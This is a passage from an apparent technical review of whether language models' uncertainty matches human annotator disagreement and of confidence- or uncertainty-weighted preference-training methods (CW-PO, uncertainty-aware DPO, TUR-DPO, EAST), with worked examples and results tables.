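The R1 family did worse on items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority. Its predicted shares for these items were closer to the real ones in only 18% of matched comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards makes models worse at modelling disagreement. They read 40 cases in which the predictions of R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, diverged. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the guidelines, as if everyone would apply them identically, while V3's discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. Forcing the R1 family to reason for longer rarely helped.

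However, this second test mostly rewards predictions near 50%. All the real shares in it lie between one third and two thirds, so a model that always answered "50%" would be wrong by at most 0.17. Even the best language model had an average error of 0.18 on the HelpSteer2 items. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human votes, had an error of only 0.09 on these items, yet its variance correlation on the random sample was 0.003. Its predictions reflected that people often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on. The results therefore show that the R1 family predicts shares that are too extreme when people are divided, but not that it is worse at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, which matters more for choosing weights.

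### Emotions and images

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three to five people had labelled each comment. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The rank correlation between the entropy of the model's labels and the entropy of the human labels was 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B.

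Part of this entropy may come from the prompt, which allowed several emotions per answer, rather than from uncertainty. A model that named the same three emotions every time would have high entropy even though its answers never varied. This would explain why GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was already 0.22 at temperature 0, where repeated answers hardly vary.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model already trained on this dataset, reached 0.47. That figure is too favourable if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data. But Ni and colleagues also found that small models trained on human votes did well on emotions and hate speech.

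The image study *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* includes a more factual task, using photographs of objects and animals with about 51 votes each, and a more subjective one, using pictures of facial expressions with up to ten votes each. The table compares the correlations. The figures from Ni and colleagues are averages over model sizes, for prompts without worked examples.

| Study | Task | Models | Model uncertainty | Correlation with spread of votes |
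|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Better chat answer (MT-Bench) | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B | Spread of verdict probabilities, no reasoning | −0.04 to 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings of chat answers (HelpSteer2) | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B | Spread of score probabilities, no reasoning | −0.01 to 0.36 |
| Ni and colleagues | More helpful chat answer (HelpSteer2) | Chat models and R1 family, 8 to 671 billion parameters | Variance of stated share | 0.14 to 0.18 |
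| Ni and colleagues | Hate speech | Same | Same | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Ni and colleagues | Three questions about emotion | Same | Same | 0.10 to 0.34 |
| Inoshita and colleagues | 28 emotion labels | Four chat models | Entropy of sampled answers | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* | Objects and animals | Eight image classifiers | Entropy of label probabilities | 0.24 to 0.35 |
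| *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* | Facial expressions | Eight image classifiers | Entropy of label probabilities | 0.42 to 0.55 |

The values are low partly because a few votes are a poor measure of how divided people are. Suppose the true share of people who prefer answer A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A model that predicted every share exactly would still have a variance correlation of only 0.45 with the votes of three annotators, 0.60 with five, and 0.89 with 25. The MT-Bench comparisons had 2.6 votes each on average. If the same limit applied there, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to roughly 0.5 with unlimited votes. Language models may therefore track human disagreement better than the table suggests.

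Noisy votes can't fully explain the low correlations, though. The task with photographs of objects had the most votes of any in the table, but the classifiers' correlations were only 0.24 to 0.35. The votes on most of those photographs were nearly unanimous, which left little disagreement to track.

### A good correlation with far too little doubt

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers follow the same order, or rise and fall together, but not whether they are similar in size. In this invented example, ten people vote on each of four pairs.

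| Votes | Vote entropy (bits) | Model's probability for the first answer | Model entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 7–3 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 5–5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The rank correlation between the model's entropy and the entropy of the human votes is 1, and the variance correlation is above 0.99. Yet the model gives 95% to one answer on a pair that splits people evenly. A rule that flags every pair with model entropy above 0.5 bits would flag none of the four. A rule that multiplies each pair's loss by 1 minus the model's entropy would give the evenly split pair a weight of 0.71, whereas using the entropy of the votes would give it a weight of 0.

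If real models behaved like this, a developer could rank the pairs by entropy and ignore the values, or use a small set of pairs with several votes to learn a curve that converts model probabilities into vote shares. A single temperature would not be enough. Dividing the model's log-odds by 3 lowers its probability on the 5–5 pair to 0.73, which is still above the vote share of 0.5, but it also lowers its probability on the 9–1 pair to 0.79, which is below the vote share of 0.9.

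Inoshita and colleagues tried both remedies on their emotion data. The more flexible one, isotonic regression, can fit any curve that never falls. It reduced the distance between the human and model distributions by 11% to 14% for three models and slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B. The corrected models were still much further from the human distributions than RoBERTa was. Too little uncertainty was therefore only part of the problem, because the models were also uncertain about the wrong comments.

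### More favourable evidence from groups of texts

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports better results with newer models. Wang and Li used two datasets and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, without reasoning. One dataset contained news sentences that five people had classified as factual, mixed or opinion. The other contained social media comments that people had checked for hate speech.

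The researchers sorted the texts into groups by how concentrated the model's probabilities were, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. Within each group they measured chance-corrected agreement among the human annotators. On the news sentences, agreement rose with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, and less steadily for Qwen. On hate speech, the middle groups followed no consistent order, but for all three models annotators agreed most on the texts where the probabilities were most concentrated.

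Grouping averages away much of the noise in individual votes, so a clear trend can appear across groups even when the correlation across single texts is weak. High concentration may still be a reasonable way to find texts on which people agree. Low or middling concentration is less informative, but a weighting rule would rely on it to identify contested pairs.

Wang and Li also compared each model's full probabilities with a version that put all the probability on the model's top category. The full probabilities were closer to the human votes for every model and dataset. For Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, using them reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.13. Some of this gain may come from hedging alone, since moving a fixed amount of probability away from the top category would also help whenever the votes are split. But among sentences that a model labelled factual, and among those it labelled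 opinion, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that label. Sentences labelled mixed showed no such trend.

Evidence from content moderation is similar but less certain. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets and found that uncertainty rose with disagreement among annotators. But its uncertainty score measures the mismatch between the model's prediction and each annotator's label. When annotators choose different labels, no prediction can match them all, so the average mismatch can rise even if the model's probabilities stay the same.

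Their other main result is that the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen. Three of the datasets had fewer than six annotators per text on average, so some of these labels may have been defensible minority views. Either way, low entropy did not mean that people agreed with the model.

### Scores on the most disputed answers

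*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected far more votes per item than most of these studies. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of ten pairs of answers. The paper compared the average human rating with the ratings of four judge models, the outputs of six reward models, and the perplexities of 56 language models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model.

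All three kinds of score correlated less with the average human rating on the answers annotators disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training on examples where people mostly agree. But selecting the most disputed answers would lower the correlation for almost any scorer. Ratings have the highest entropy when they are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and their average is then close to 3. The most disputed answers therefore have similar averages, which leaves little variation for a score to correlate with. The same applies to pairs with nearly even votes.

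The experiment also doesn't compare a model's uncertainty with human disagreement, so it can't show whether the models were less certain about the disputed answers. But it shows that a score's success on a whole dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on the disputed part.

### Disagreement among several models

A developer could also ask several models and see whether they disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide the best evidence for this approach in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and all three researchers coded the texts themselves. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, classified the texts using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the researchers. A group of 165 crowd workers also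 disagreed more on those texts, although they agreed with the researchers less often than the models did.

When Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models. This suggests much of the disagreement came from unclear texts and rules, which are hard for any reader. The coders were also doctoral students with similar training, which left little room for differences in taste or values. Some preference pairs are contested for a similar reason, since about a fifth of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues read had an underspecified task. Human disagreement over length may not show up among the models, because thirteen models with similar preferences could all choose the longer answer.

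The eight classifiers in the image study were alike, in that they learned from the same labels and had similar accuracy. Disagreement among their predicted labels had a correlation of 0.32 with human disagreement on objects and 0.42 on facial expressions. The average of their entropies had higher correlations, of 0.36 and 0.57. On the photographs of objects, all eight classifiers chose the same label for 93% of the images on which people were unanimous, but also for 78% of those on which people disagreed. The 78% includes many easy images, because one mistaken vote out of 51 is enough to make an image count as divided, but the classifiers' agreement was still weak evidence that people were unanimous.

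Language models from different companies may also be less independent than they seem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write 50 answers each to 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between answers from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers involved a weaver. Models that write similar answers may not make similar judgments, but shared training data could cause both.

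### Why the results differ

A model's uncertainty may track human disagreement better when the cause of the disagreement is visible in the item. A blurred face, an ambiguous sentence or a doubtful factual claim can make both people and models uncertain. When people disagree because they want different things, the text may show no sign of it. Whether a task is factual or subjective may explain the results less well. GPT-4o's uncertainty on HelpSteer2 matched people's on correctness and not on verbosity, but the image classifiers did better on facial expressions, the more subjective task, than on objects.

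Results from small models trained on human votes support this explanation. Ni and colleagues found that the variance correlation of DeBERTa, another small model, was 0.55 on hate speech and between 0.29 and 0.53 on emotions, but only 0.02 on HelpSteer2 preferences. Training a small model on votes was therefore not enough to predict which pairs of chat answers would divide people, although Zhang and colleagues had modest success with a larger model.

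Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably also contributes. It often rewards a single correct or preferred answer, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and training on a model's own labels can push them further. But if this sharpening only rescales a judge's confidence, it doesn't change which two-way choices the judge is more or less certain about, as with Gemma in the previous section. Such rescaling can explain why models express too little uncertainty, but not why they are so often uncertain about the wrong pairs.

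Sampling complicates this because ten identical answers can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999. In the emotion study, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.11 to 0.21. Nearly all of the gain occurred between 0 and 0.3, and no model exceeded a correlation of 0.23 at any single temperature.

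## Giving more weight to pairs a model is confident about

A model's confidence may help a developer choose which labels to rely on, because confident verdicts match the recorded labels more often than doubtful ones. It is a poor guide, however, to whether people disagree about a pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses this idea of relying on confident labels in a training method called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). The next section describes some methods that favour uncertain pairs instead.

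### How CW-PO works

CW-PO uses two models. The first is a small helper, with 125 million or 500 million parameters. Afzali and colleagues replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, then train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on a random 30% of the labelled pairs (20% in one experiment). The helper then scores both answers in every remaining pair, and the answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. Any human labels on these pairs play no part. Finally, the researchers train a larger model on the helper's labels and multiply each pair's loss by

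C = 2(σ(Δ) − 0.5),

where Δ is the gap between the helper's two scores. The helper's own choice always has a probability σ(Δ) of at least 0.5, so C runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. In terms of the label probability p, C is |2p − 1|. The weight works with DPO and with several of its variants, and CW-DPO is the version for DPO.

The weight can reduce the influence of wrong labels if the helper is reasonably well calibrated. Suppose it is right on 90% of one half of the pairs and 55% of the other half, so that 72.5% of its labels are right overall. Pairs in the first half get a weight of 0.80 and those in the second half get 0.10, so about 86% of the total weight falls on correct labels.

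At the start of training, when the larger model has p = 0.5, weighting by C has the same effect as replacing each hard label with the helper's probability. Both give a push of C/2 towards the helper's choice. Later, training on the helper's probabilities stops pushing once the larger model matches them, whereas CW-DPO keeps pushing towards 1, only more slowly on pairs with a low C. If the helper gives its choice a probability of 0.55, the weight delays overconfidence on that pair but doesn't prevent it.

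Here are the weights for the five example pairs if the helper is the scorer that produced p. The last column gives the initial push towards the answer that most annotators preferred. Under plain DPO, this push would be 0.50 for every pair.

| Pair | Votes | p | Helper's label | C | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | As recorded | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | As recorded | 0.10 | 0.05 |
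| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | Reversed | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | As recorded | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | As recorded | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On pair 3, the helper contradicts all five annotators, and because it supplies the label, the larger model learns to prefer the response they rejected. This pair pushes the model in the wrong direction eight times as strongly as pair 2, which is also unanimous, pushes it in the right one. C depends only on p, so pair 4, on which the annotators disagreed, counts as much as pair 1, and pair 5 counts as little as pair 2.

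Reversals like the one on pair 3 must be common, because the helpers agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. Some of these reversals probably correct mistakes. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, a user asks which foods curb the appetite. The annotator preferred an answer about drinking water and exercising, while the helper preferred one that named salads, beans and nuts, with C = 0.9995. Other reversals look more like differences of opinion. For a question about ant stings, both answers offer plausible first aid, and the helper reversed the annotator's choice with C = 0.96.

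The paper describes C as well calibrated because it is bounded between 0 and 1, but a bounded score can still be far too confident. A calibrated helper that is right 64% of the time would have an average C of 0.28.

### Results by dataset and model

Afzali and colleagues measure success by "gold reward accuracy", the share of test prompts on which an existing reward model scores the trained model's answer above the answer from the model before preference training. A score of 50% means no improvement. Besides HH-RLHF, they use UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. The helpers and trained models come from the OPT (2022) and Qwen2.5 families.

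The baselines for CW-DPO are DPO on the recorded labels and the method from *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025), which trains on a small model's labels without weighting the pairs. All three methods train the larger model on the same pairs.

| Helper and trained model | Dataset | Recorded labels | Tao and Li | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M, 6.7B | HH-RLHF | 56.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 |
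| OPT 125M, 6.7B | TL;DR | 57.5 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| OPT 125M, 13B | HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| OPT 125M, 13B | TL;DR | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| OPT 125M, 13B | UltraFeedback | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B | HH-RLHF | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B | TL;DR | 55.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 14B | HH-RLHF | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 14B | TL;DR | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
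| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 14B | UltraFeedback | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

CW-DPO beats the recorded labels (GPT-4's, on UltraFeedback) in nine of these ten comparisons. Its advantage is more than seven points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about two for the 14-billion one. Afzali and colleagues generally found smaller gains for larger models, so it is uncertain how much a current frontier model would benefit.

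The idea for CW-PO came from an experiment that used no weights and kept only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence. Training on this subset gave better results than training on the human-labelled set, on every dataset and for both models tested. But the human-labelled results vary so much between experiments that this finding is less secure than it seems. The table compares the subset with the human baseline from the same experiment and with a separate run on the full human-labelled dataset.

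| Trained model | Data | Most confident 30% | Human labels, same experiment | All human labels, separate run | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Harmless | 72.3 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | Helpful | 70.1 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | Both | 67.7 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless | 70.6 | 65.1 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Helpful | 58.7 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
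| Qwen2.5 7B | Both | 71.3 | 61.8 | 72.7 | 75.2 |

The subset beats the first baseline by 3.3 to 9.5 points. It clearly beats the second only on the harmlessness data, roughly ties it on helpfulness, and loses to it when the two datasets are combined. CW-DPO, which keeps all the helper's pairs and weights them, does better, beating the second baseline in five of the six rows.

The function that converts confidence into a weight also seems to matter. Using σ(Δ) itself, which still gives half the maximum weight to pairs where the model has no preference between the two responses, lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

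### How strong the evidence is

Each result comes from a single training run, because of the cost. Afzali and colleagues estimate the spread by dividing the test prompts into three groups, and find standard deviations of up to 5.3 points. This measures how much results vary with the choice of test prompts, but not how much they vary with randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Their most striking claim, that CW-DPO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them, depends on a difference of 0.6 points (70.3 to 69.7).

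The comparison with Tao and Li's method doesn't isolate the effect of the weight either, since the two methods train their helpers differently. Tao and Li's helper is a language model trained with DPO, and it agreed with the human labels on HH-RLHF only 52% to 53% of the time, little better than chance. Yet the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the helper's labels scored 81.4 on gold reward accuracy, higher than when it was trained on human labels. Gold reward accuracy may therefore depend heavily on something other than label quality.

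The models' different starting points are one possible explanation. Before preference training, each larger model learns to imitate the preferred answers, which the helper chooses under CW-DPO and people choose in the human baseline. If each score compares a model with its own starting point, a worse starting point makes the improvement look larger. Some starting points were poor, since the model repeated its instructions before preference training in two of the three summaries printed for comparison. A direct comparison of the trained models avoids this problem and also favours CW-DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model scored the CW-DPO model's answer higher than the human-label model's on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets tested.

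The evaluator's scores may be biased towards CW-DPO because the evaluator and the helper are both reward models. A larger reward model may give high scores to the same traits that a small one recognises with confidence, such as a direct answer or a certain length. GPT-4 as a judge gave similar results, with CW-DPO ahead of the recorded labels in five of six comparisons for the largest models. But neither evaluator measures how well the trained model serves people with minority preferences, so the gains could reflect a model that follows majority taste more closely on contested pairs.

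### A helper's confidence and the model's own

CW-PO computes its weights once, before the larger model starts training. The formula could not use the larger model's own confidence in place of the helper's, because the larger model's p starts at 0.5 on every pair. Every C would then be 0, and the model would never learn.

Each update therefore depends on two label probabilities. The helper's probability sets C, and the larger model's probability, p, sets the DPO factor 1 − p. When the larger model gives a wrong label a low probability, that factor grows, which strengthens the push towards the wrong label instead of countering the helper's error. On pair 3, suppose the larger model gives the helper's reversed label a probability of only 0.2. The push towards that label is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, compared with 0.40 at the start.

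A frozen helper prevents the trained model from raising the weights of pairs it already favours, a feedback loop that a later section examines, but the helper also becomes outdated. Afzali and colleagues tried an online version, in which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model writes new answers during training and the helper labels them. This version scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF and 46.2 on TL;DR, while online DPO with an existing reward model of about the same size as the helper scored 85.3 and 66.9. The helper was trained on the dataset's answers, and the new ones were quite different. *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2026) found a similar limit on a related task. Small models could estimate a larger model's confidence on familiar data, but much less well on other datasets.

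The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in the helper's training data also affects the larger model. When the helper was trained on 80% helpfulness data and 20% harmlessness data instead of an even split, the larger model's helpfulness score rose from 63.6 to 67.1 and its harmlessness score fell from 60.5 to 56.1. The larger model's own training pairs were evenly balanced in both cases.

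### Keeping the human label

An earlier method, uncertainty-aware DPO, also takes its weights from a separate model but doesn't change the recorded label. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on about 433,000 pairs and ran it repeatedly with dropout to get a distribution of scores for each answer. They combined epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into one number, U, which ranges from 0 to e (about 2.72). A pair's weight is e − U divided by the average of e − U over the dataset, so the average weight is 1.

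U measures how uncertain the reward model is, regardless of which answer the label names, and it usually falls as the reward gap grows. On pair 3, where the reward model is confidently wrong, uncertainty-aware DPO would probably give a fairly high weight to the correct human label, while CW-PO gives a high weight to the reverse. If the human label is wrong and the reward model is confidently right, CW-PO corrects the label, while uncertainty-aware DPO reinforces the mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest removing pairs whose label the reward model contradicts, but this would also remove pair 3. Neither CW-PO nor uncertainty-aware DPO helps with pair 4.

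GPT-4 compared each trained model with the same model before DPO. The score is 100 if wins and losses are equal, and 200 if the trained model always wins. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the weights raised the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's score from 100.0 to 107.5 with one dataset and from 105.0 to 115.0 with another, but lowered it from 121.3 to 120.0 with a third. The first gain amounts to five more wins and one fewer loss.

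The learning rate complicates these comparisons because it decreased during training with plain DPO but stayed constant with the weights. The schedules did match for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and its score rose with the weights from 103.8 to 111.3 on Vicuna-Bench and from 104.4 to 105.6 on MT-Bench. There is therefore some evidence that the weights help, but it comes from small tests.

### Confidence in the answers

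*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the two answers in a pair are reliable enough for a comparison between them to be informative. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that builds a set of answers with a chosen chance of including a correct one. The method scores each answer by how unusual it is. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the score is lower for answers that appear often among repeated samples or resemble the most common one. The paper uses 100 calibration examples to determine how unusual an answer can be and still be included in the set.

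The researchers build two sets, with coverages of 50% and 80%. Each set has its own weight, and a pair with one answer from each set gets the average of the two weights. The statistical guarantee applies to a whole set, though, and doesn't identify which of its answers is correct.

This weight cannot be computed from p or the votes, so the five pairs could have any weights. It also does not indicate which answer is better. Two typical, competent answers that differ mainly in length could get a high weight even if people were split equally between them.

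Across three datasets and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the weights raised the average quality score assigned by GPT-4o by 0.5 to 1.6 points out of 100 with DPO, and by 0.3 to 1.5 with the older reward-model procedure. For one model and dataset, Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried weights based on confidence in the preference itself. Weighting by the confidence a language model stated in words or numbers gave worse results than plain DPO.

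### Confidence in the reasoning

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, look inside the answers. A language model splits each answer into claims and draws a small graph of which claims support which others. It repeats this three times with slight changes to the prompt or the sampling. If the graphs differ, the answer's reasoning counts as unstable. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each claim is correct, and probabilities near 0.5 add to the uncertainty. (Abas and colleagues call this second part aleatoric, although it measures a verifier's doubt and not variation among people.)

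TUR-DPO weights each pair by 1.2 / (1 + ū), where ū is the average uncertainty of the two answers, and limits the weight to between 0.05 and 1. A pair with ū of 0.2 or less gets full weight, and one with ū = 1 gets 0.6. TUR-DPO also adds a reward difference to the DPO margin, based on how accurate and well supported the two answers are.

The TUR-DPO paper tests whether the method withstands bad labels by reversing a random share of the training labels and measuring performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

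| Labels reversed | DPO | TUR-DPO | Share of clean result kept, DPO | Share kept, TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 | 96% | 97% |
| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 | 81% | 89% |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 | 72% | 82% |

Abas and colleagues call these figures win rates and credit the uncertainty weights for the smaller decline. But the weight depends only on the two answers, not on which one is labeled as better, so reversing a label doesn't change the weight. If the reversals are random, an average of 20% of the total weight will fall on reversed labels, the same share as without weights.

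The reward difference does not explain the result either, at least in the loss as printed. A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ(M + γΔr), where Δr is the reward difference and γ sets its strength. M is 0 at the start of training. If γ = 1 and the reward difference is 1 in favour of the better answer, this factor is 0.27 when the label is correct and 0.73 when it is reversed, so the reversed label initially has more influence.

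Testing the weights without the reward difference on reversed labels would help settle the matter. With clean labels, they gave a score of 58.9 on GSM8K, almost the same as plain DPO.

### Why random reversals say little about contested pairs

Random reversals are a mild form of noise. If everyone prefers answer A on a group of similar pairs and a fifth of the labels are reversed, 80% of the labels still favour A. A model that averages over many such pairs will still learn to prefer A. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 25% of its labels corrupted at random, and the model remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. Its average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.804, compared with 0.757 at 50% corruption. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a weighting rule has identified bad labels.

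Real mistakes are also less evenly distributed. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a preference is reversed depends on the prompt and the two answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, reverses preferences more often in close cases and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. An image segmentation study, *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), adds noise only to nearly tied pairs in one test, because people's errors were concentrated there.

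Uniform reversals are easier for a model to find because many fall on clear pairs, where a good model's large margin contradicts the wrong label. On close pairs, the margin gives little evidence of an error. Luo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of pairs have margins below some limit, no method using one label per pair can identify every reversal as the dataset grows. Their sufficient condition for finding every reversal requires margins somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that means a margin above 9 on every pair, or a probability of 0.9999.

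Even a test with realistic errors is valid only if each pair has a correct label, and contested pairs may not have one. This isn't an issue for GSM8K, whose problems each have a single right answer. A reversed label on pair 1 is an error that a training method should resist. But two of the five annotators chose the reversed label on pair 4. A reversal test would count their preference as noise, so a method would score better by ignoring it.

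## Giving more weight to examples a model is unsure about

Some methods give more weight to examples a model is uncertain about, because it has less to learn from those it already gets right with confidence. The idea comes from active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. CW-PO does the reverse and gives the least weight to pairs on which its helper model is uncertain.

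### How much an uncertain label is worth

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one vote between two answers provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the margin between them, where p is the probability that the vote favors the first answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one vote on an evenly matched pair is worth about five on a lopsided one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

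The information a pair provides also depends on how much its two answers differ in the model's internal representation. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing the pairs with p closest to 0.5 worked less well than D-optimal design, a classical statistical method that also selects for variety among the pairs. An existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment did not include human disagreement.

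This argument is about which votes to collect, and it applies only partly to votes a developer already has. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the labels are genuine votes, training with equal weights already gives the least noisy estimate from a large dataset. Extra weight on uncertain pairs has to help in some other way, such as speeding up training that would otherwise stop too early or reducing the influence of wrong labels.

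*Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) trained image and text classifiers with each example weighted by p̄(1 − p̄) plus a small constant, where p̄ is the average probability the model has given the example's recorded class so far. The weight is small for examples the model always gets right, from which it has little left to learn, and for those it always gets wrong, which may be mislabelled. The weighting began after a period of ordinary training, because the model's early uncertainty estimates are not informative. The paper's methods reduced test error by 1% to 18%, even on datasets with few labelling mistakes.

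An evenly split vote can also contain very little information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who have limited attention and may miss part of the difference between two answers. If the true difference is Δ and raters respond to a fraction β of it, the better answer wins a vote with probability p = σ(βΔ), and each vote contains β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ. For example, raters might fully notice a difference of 0.2 in one pair but notice only a tenth of a difference of 2 in another, because fluent writing hides a flaw in one of the answers. Both pairs split 55 to 45, but a vote on the second contains a hundredth as much information about Δ. By Xing's formula, identifying the better answer with 95% reliability takes at least 82 votes on either pair.

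### EAST: disagreement among a model's own answers

*Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics problems. In self-training, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model then trains on the correct solutions. The paper's method, EAST, gives more weight to problems on which the model's answers vary more.

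The model first writes 128 solutions to each problem, and problems with no correct solution are left out. EAST then groups the solutions by final answer and computes the entropy

h = −Σ s_j log s_j,

where s_j is the share of solutions in group j. The weight of problem i is

f(h_i) = h_i^a × N / (h_1^a + … + h_N^a),

where N is the number of problems. The weights are never negative and average 1, so they do not change the overall learning rate. The exponent a controls how strongly they favour uncertain problems. All weights are equal at a = 0, and a negative a favours confident problems instead.

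Here is an example with three problems and ten solutions each:

| Problem | Solutions per final answer | Entropy (bits) | Weight, a = 1 | Weight, a = 2 | Weight, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| B | 5 correct, 3 and 2 wrong | 1.49 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| C | 1 correct, 9 wrong in the same way | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Problems A and C get the same weight, although the model has nearly mastered A and is confidently wrong on C. Wang, Deng and colleagues intended this, because they expected a model to be hard to correct where it is confident. They also tried weighting problems by the share of wrong solutions, and by how often the most common wrong answer appeared. Both alternatives would give C more weight than A, but both performed worse than entropy weighting, and the second performed worst.

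They combined the weights with three training losses. Supervised fine-tuning imitates correct solutions, DPO uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and KTO learns from single solutions marked good or bad. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by two Llama models, first without weights and then with EAST. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | MATH, 1B | GSM8K, 8B | MATH, 8B |
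|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 28.5 | 82.8 | 50.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 → 51.8 | 28.4 → 29.4 | 85.0 → 86.1 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| DPO | 50.2 → 51.9 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 84.6 → 85.4 | 50.1 → 50.9 |
| KTO | 53.0 → 53.0 | 28.8 → 29.9 | 83.9 → 85.1 | 48.9 → 51.0 |

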